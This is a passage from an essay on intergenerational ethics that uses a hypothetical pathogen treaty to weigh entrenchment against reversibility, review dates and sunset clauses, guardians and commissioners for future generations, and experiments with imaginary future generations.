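But simply counting options gives an odd result when extinction is possible. Suppose again that the treaty raises humanity's chance of surviving engineered pathogens for two centuries from 96 to 99 per cent. Without it, later people would lose 4 per cent of their options on average, because in 4 per cent of cases they would lose everything. With the treaty and the destruction of the samples, they would lose almost 21 per cent on average. Few people would conclude that the treaty was a mistake, since the options it removes matter far less than survival. Options therefore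 need to be weighted by importance, and people who disagree about proportion will also disagree about the weights.

### Hard to evade and hard to undo

The table compares how someone could evade each kind of measure with what later people would need in order to undo it.

| Measure | Who could evade it | What undoing it would take |
|---|---|---|
| Records and teaching | Anyone who remains unconvinced | A change of mind |
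| Bonds and supervised suppliers | Anyone who will pay the price or can find another supplier | New rules, perhaps within a few years |
| Entrenched law | Governments that cheat in secret or replace the treaty | A supermajority |
| Universal surveillance | Mainly the people who run it | The cooperation of the people who run it |
| Altered motives | The few people whom the treatment misses | A wish to change back, which treated people may lack |
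| AI enforcement | Possibly nobody | Possibly more power than anyone has |

The measures hardest to evade are mostly the hardest to undo, because whatever stops a reckless laboratory from escaping the ban can also stop a well-informed majority from lifting it. Freedom from domination and reversibility can also conflict. If the signatories destroy the samples, nobody gains power over the researchers, but the samples may be gone for good. Monitoring laboratories instead keeps the samples available, but puts the researchers under the power of whoever runs the monitoring.

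Careful design can reduce the conflict between making an agreement secure and allowing its repeal. Finnveden and colleagues observe that an institution could be stable against everything except certain people's decisions. AI systems might therefore enforce the pathogen treaty until an agreed number of regional assemblies voted to repeal it. Suppose there are ten assemblies voting independently, each with a 90 per cent chance of voting for repeal when there is a good reason and a 10 per cent chance when there is not. If repeal requires all ten, it will pass only about 35 per cent of the time when there is a good reason. If it requires seven, it will pass about 99 per cent of the time when there is a good reason, and only about once in 110,000 votes when there is not.

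Those figures hold only if the assemblies make their mistakes independently. In a war or an epidemic, the same fear might move all of them at once, as it moved five of Russia's neighbours to leave the landmine convention in the same summer. The voting rule could also become unfair. If most people moved to three of the ten regions, the other seven could lift the ban against the majority's wishes, and the AI systems would comply.

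## Review dates and representatives as substitutes for a voice

The regional assemblies in the last example could lift the ban, but only if somebody raised the question. A bad rule can survive for decades because nobody gets round to changing it. The signatories of the pathogen treaty could avoid this by setting dates on which their successors must review it. They could also appoint someone to speak for those successors during the negotiations.

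### A date for looking again

A sunset clause ends a rule on a set date unless people renew it, as Jefferson wanted for all laws. Most constitutions instead stay in force until enough people object. Tremmel would keep that default but add a compulsory review about every 25 years.

Under Tremmel's proposal, a reform commission would gather requests from citizens and experts, sit for no more than a year, and suggest changes to individual clauses. These changes would have to pass through the country's normal amendment procedure. If they failed, the old text would stand, so no generation could end up without a constitution. People could also amend it between reviews. Tremmel's interval of 25 years, like Jefferson's of nineteen, is roughly the time it takes for newcomers to make up half of the voters.

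Tremmel does not think a constitution's survival shows that people support it. In his example, amendments need the votes of 75 per cent of citizens, and for a hundred years between 67 and 74 per cent have wanted to abolish the right to carry weapons in public. This majority fails every time, but the right does not have the people's tacit consent. Tremmel also compares Norway, which has changed its constitution about 200 times since 1814, with the United States, which has done so only 18 times if the ten amendments of the Bill of Rights count as one. He attributes the difference to the amendment rules, since members of Congress propose around 90 amendments a year.

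A commission would help when enough people want a change but nobody has organised them. It would not help the 74 per cent in his example, because its proposals would face the same threshold.

Fourteen American states have a similar system, asking voters every 9 to 20 years whether to call a constitutional convention. Tremmel cites a 1970 count showing that voters had been asked 72 times and said yes 29 times, but only 21 conventions met, because governments or legislatures resisted the other eight. His commissions would start work automatically, without a preliminary vote.

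### What one careless generation can do

For the pathogen treaty, the choice of default matters most when a generation is careless. Suppose the parties review the treaty every 25 years, or seven times before its two-hundredth anniversary. At each review there is a 10 per cent chance that the generation is too distracted to act, and a 1 per cent chance that it is determined to end the ban and has the votes. If the treaty lapses unless renewed, either kind of generation will end it, and it has about a 44 per cent chance of lasting two hundred years. If it stands unless repealed, only a determined generation can end it, and the chance is about 93 per cent.

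If a distracted generation let the ban expire under a sunset clause, people who later wanted it back would have to negotiate it again, perhaps with states that had already opened laboratories and would demand something for closing them. If the treaty instead stood unless repealed, a distracted generation would pass it on with all its faults. Patients with a new disease might have to wait 25 years for the next review. Most could not wait that long, so the treaty would also need a quick procedure for medical exemptions.

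Neither default can stop a generation that is determined to make the organism. At most, that generation would have to repeal the treaty openly, or let it lapse, before starting work.

The signatories could choose different defaults for different clauses. The ban on releasing a deadly organism could stand unless repealed, while the 60 days' notice for inspectors could expire unless renewed. The threshold of 30 per cent mortality will need revision, but if it expired, laboratories would have no common limit. The treaty could require the parties to reconsider the figure by a certain date and keep the old one in force until they agreed on another.

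### Conditions for binding people for their own good

Iñigo González-Ricoy thinks sunset clauses are especially ill-suited to constitutional provisions meant to protect future people, because much of the value of these provisions comes from lasting. A country has less reason to close profitable laboratories under a ban it expects to lapse in twenty years. He cites Alan Jacobs and Scott Matthews, who found that citizens are less willing to support long-term policies if they think later politicians will abandon them.

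He also points out that fixed dates restrict people. A generation that is content with its constitution may resent having to go through a costly process to decide whether to keep it. A scheduled revision may also attract less public debate than one that citizens have demanded.

González-Ricoy separates two complaints later people might have. One is that the provision no longer suits their interests. Drafters can reduce this problem by protecting only basic interests, such as physical survival, or by writing general principles that courts can adapt. A ban on "unreasonably dangerous" organisms would probably remain suitable for longer than one with a threshold of 30 per cent, although it would give inspectors less guidance.

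The other complaint is that later people never agreed to the provision and cannot easily change it. This complaint holds even if the provision suits them perfectly. General principles do little to address it, since they leave the updating to judges, whom citizens usually do not elect. González-Ricoy therefore considers how people adopt the provision, and suggests letting citizens start the process by petition. A convention of ordinary citizens, perhaps chosen by lot with some seats reserved for minorities, would write the text. The public would debate it on a national holiday and then vote in a referendum with a minimum turnout. Critics who took part would have little ground for complaint, and later critics could change the provision by an equally demanding process.

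González-Ricoy concedes that later citizens could still object that they were not there. He therefore proposes a compulsory convention at least once in each person's lifetime, with the old text remaining in force unless a new one passes the same demanding tests. Tremmel's proposal is similar, but he wants a commission with a narrower task because a convention might rewrite everything. If some objection remains, González-Ricoy thinks the benefits of protecting future people probably outweigh it.

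The pathogen treaty would do badly on these conditions, because governments usually negotiate treaties without a citizens' convention and many ratify them without a referendum. González-Ricoy also thinks that clauses nobody can ever amend are very unlikely to be legitimate by the standard of fair procedure, though he allows that very high stakes might justify giving up some legitimacy. The signatories could appeal to the stakes to defend the ban on release, but they could hardly defend making the 30 per cent figure permanent in the same way.

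### Speaking for people who cannot choose a speaker

Reviews cannot help anyone before the first review date, and after an extinction nobody would be left to hold a review. A representative could object earlier. *Global Climate Governance, Short-Termism, and the Vulnerability of Future Generations* (Caney, 2022) describes how Malta proposed a guardian of future generations at a UN conference in 1992. Malta pointed out that societies already appoint guardians for other people who cannot defend their own interests, such as children and people with severe cognitive disabilities. The UN guardian would argue for future people before any institution whose decisions could significantly affect the future of the species.

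Future people cannot authorise the guardian who represents them. This doesn't rule out having one, since courts sometimes appoint a guardian for unborn heirs in a dispute over a family trust. But a judge supervises that guardian, and the heirs' interests are mostly financial. At the UN, the governments that a guardian was supposed to criticise would have a large part in choosing her. Caney reports that some countries resisted a high commissioner for future generations, a post that the General Assembly would have to create. The Secretary-General could appoint a special envoy more easily, but an envoy might have less influence.

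Future people also cannot hold the guardian to account. A child may grow up and sue a guardian who wasted her inheritance, but nobody born two hundred years from now can sue or dismiss today's guardian. If living governments can dismiss the guardian, she has a reason not to annoy them, but if they cannot, she may pass off her own opinions as the wishes of future people. Publishing her reasons would at least let others check whether they concerned future interests.

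The guardian can safely say that people in two hundred years would rather not die in a plague. She knows much less about how they would weigh that danger against a cure, and they would disagree among themselves. Future generations will include both the patients with the new disease and the neighbours who fear a leak, and one guardian cannot argue wholeheartedly for both. Caney describes a proposal from the Mary Robinson Foundation for a commission instead of a single official, partly so that members from poor countries could take part. He adds that a commission could better reflect competing visions of the future. Its members could argue openly over the medical exemption, but a government could also follow the advice of whichever member agreed with it.

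### Experiments with an imaginary future generation

Researchers in Japan have tested whether a stand-in changes what a group decides. In *Negotiating with the future*, Kamijo, Komiya and colleagues (2016) divided 180 students into 12 chains, each with five "generations" of three people. Each generation had ten minutes to choose between two sums of money and decide how to share the one it chose. The first could take 3,600 yen or 2,700 yen. Taking the larger sum reduced both sums by 900 yen for the next generation, while taking the smaller one left them unchanged. If every generation took the larger sum, the fifth got nothing.

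In seven of the chains, one member of each generation drew a card instructing her to negotiate on behalf of later generations. Her own payment still depended on what her group chose and how it shared the money. Of the 35 groups with a representative, 21 (60 per cent) took the smaller, sustainable sum, compared with 7 of the 25 groups (28 per cent) without one.

The stand-ins seem to have persuaded some of the others. Just before the decision, 54 per cent of the ordinary members in their groups favoured the sustainable choice, almost twice the share in groups without a stand-in. A questionnaire identified players who generally care about other people's outcomes. When all three members were of this kind, a stand-in made little difference (8 of 14 groups chose sustainably with one and 7 of 16 without). The effect was larger in the other groups, where 13 of 21 chose sustainably with a stand-in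 and none of 9 did without.

These numbers are small, and the decisions were not independent, because each group could see on a whiteboard what the earlier groups in its chain had chosen. Kamijo and colleagues also warn that Japanese students may have felt pressure to do what their professors seemed to want. The "future generation" consisted of people sitting in the waiting room, and the stand-in made up a third of the group, a far larger share than she would have in a parliament.

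Caney distinguishes reforms that remove a problem from those that only reduce it, and the stand-ins clearly belong in the second category. In the game, only one of the seven chains with stand-ins chose sustainably in all five generations. Each lapse cost later groups only 900 yen, but a lapse under the pathogen treaty might do more serious harm.

Other studies have asked people to take the point of view of future generations. In *Intergenerational sustainability is enhanced by taking the perspective of future generations* (Shahen, Kotani and Saijo, 2021), players imagined themselves in the next generation and made a request to the present one before they chose. *The impact of imaginary future generations on the preference for carbon tax* (Kuo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that this made them 15.8 per cent more likely to choose sustainably. In the 2026 paper's own online survey in Taiwan,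 with 950 valid responses, imagining a future generation raised the probability of choosing a carbon tax by 11 per cent, though nobody had to pay the tax. But the paper also cites research in Bangladesh, where stand-ins had a significant effect in rural areas but little effect in cities, and another study in which the method did not increase donations to environmental groups.

Players' choices also depend on which future people they imagine. In two experiments with 1,393 and 1,781 participants, *Ingroup favoritism and outgroup derogation in intergenerational cooperation* found that people chose more sustainably when they expected members of their own group to benefit, and more selfishly when they expected outsiders to benefit. The larger experiment defined the groups by nationality, Japanese and Chinese. If each delegation to the pathogen talks brought its own stand-in for future generations,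 she might speak mainly for her own country's descendants, and a rival country's descendants might need someone else to defend them.

*Reconciling intergenerational conflicts with imaginary future generations* (Hara, Yoshioka and colleagues, 2017) describes an early attempt to use the method outside the laboratory, in public deliberations in a Japanese municipality.

### Two commissioners and a declaration

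A 2015 law created a Future Generations Commissioner for Wales. The commissioner can review how public bodies take account of the long term and recommend changes. The bodies must publish a response and are supposed to follow the advice unless they have a good reason not to, but the commissioner cannot veto their decisions. The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, opposed a new motorway near Newport, which the Welsh government cancelled in 2019. The First Minister cited its cost as well as its environmental effects, so it is unclear how much her objection mattered. Welsh ministers choose the commissioner, and the current one, Derek Walker, began a seven-year term in 2023.

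The European Union's first commissioner for intergenerational fairness, Glenn Micallef, took office in December 2024 for a term that runs to 2029. In a Common Dreams opinion piece (2025), a contributor to the strategy he is responsible for describes his task as "making sure decisions taken today do not harm future generations". The strategy was still in preparation in September 2025. Micallef has more direct influence than the Welsh commissioner because he belongs to the body that proposes EU laws. But its 27 members decide together, and he is also responsible for youth, culture and sport.

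The UN General Assembly adopted a Declaration on Future Generations in September 2024, together with a Pact for the Future that lists 56 actions. The declaration commits governments politically but not legally, and gives future people no representative with power over anyone. It notes a proposal for a special envoy but does not create the post. The Assembly plans to review progress at its session beginning in September 2028.

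None of these arrangements could have stopped a government from opening a forbidden laboratory. The Welsh and EU commissioners can raise long-term concerns and make them embarrassing to ignore. This may help a good deal with everyday policy, where harm builds up over many decisions, but much less when a government secretly decides to take a single enormous risk.

### More power and less legitimacy

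Such bodies could have more power, but then it matters more that the people they represent did not choose them. Otten calls this the legitimacy-effectiveness dilemma in *Strong External Representation of Future Generations*. An adviser raises no democratic objection but may have no effect. Giving an official the power to block laws may protect future generations, but it lets that official overrule the voters.

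Otten rejects the idea that power must reduce legitimacy. He argues that if democracy requires including everyone whose interests a decision affects, then excluding future people is undemocratic. He would give representatives outside parliament a veto over laws that would seriously harm future people.

Even if future people are entitled to a share of power, that does not entitle any particular official to use it for them. Suppose most countries agree on a medical exemption to the pathogen treaty, with strict conditions, and the representative vetoes it because she thinks the risk of a leak is too high. The patients it would have helped have been overruled by someone whom neither they nor their descendants chose. If she is mistaken, many future people will lose a cure as well. In *Constitutions and Future Generations*, Gosseries stresses that a representative would need a properly defined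 mandate, and a narrow one would limit this kind of mistake.

A power to delay decisions may be a better compromise. In 2001 Israel's parliament created a Commission for Future Generations, whose head could hold up a bill by demanding time to study it. But parliament named no successor when his term ended in 2006 and later abolished the post. More power can therefore make a body less effective in the long run if it provokes the people who can close it. A right to delay only irreversible steps would provoke them less often. The representative might, for instance, be able to delay the destruction of the last samples by two years, but not routine changes to the inspection rules.

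### Consent, influence, account and burden

Consent is the hardest part of a voice to replace. A representative cannot consent for people who never chose her. A vote to renew the treaty comes closest to consent, but it shows only that a majority of those voting agreed at the time. A treaty that survives a review under Tremmel's rules may have even less support, since most people may have wanted to change it but fallen short of the threshold.

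Reviews give later people influence over the terms and let them use knowledge that the negotiators lacked, but by then some decisions may be irreversible. Later people could use a review to raise the threshold of 30 per cent, but not to recover samples that the signatories had destroyed. A representative of future people could object while the samples still existed, but would have to guess whether anyone would need them.

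A review after 25 years would also let some people born after the treaty was signed question its makers in person. A minister who signed at 45 would be 70 at the first review, but would almost certainly be dead by the third, 50 years later. A representative of future generations can criticise ministers while they still need votes, but the criticism will worry them only if living voters care about the future.

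Review dates and representatives protect people against different unfair burdens. Later generations can use a review to relax a treaty that is too strict, but a review may come too late to fix one that is too weak, because the laboratories may already exist or the catastrophe may already have happened. A representative with a power of delay offers more protection against a weak treaty. The reviews would need a representative as well, because the people who reconsider the treaty after 25 years will also be deciding for people not yet born.
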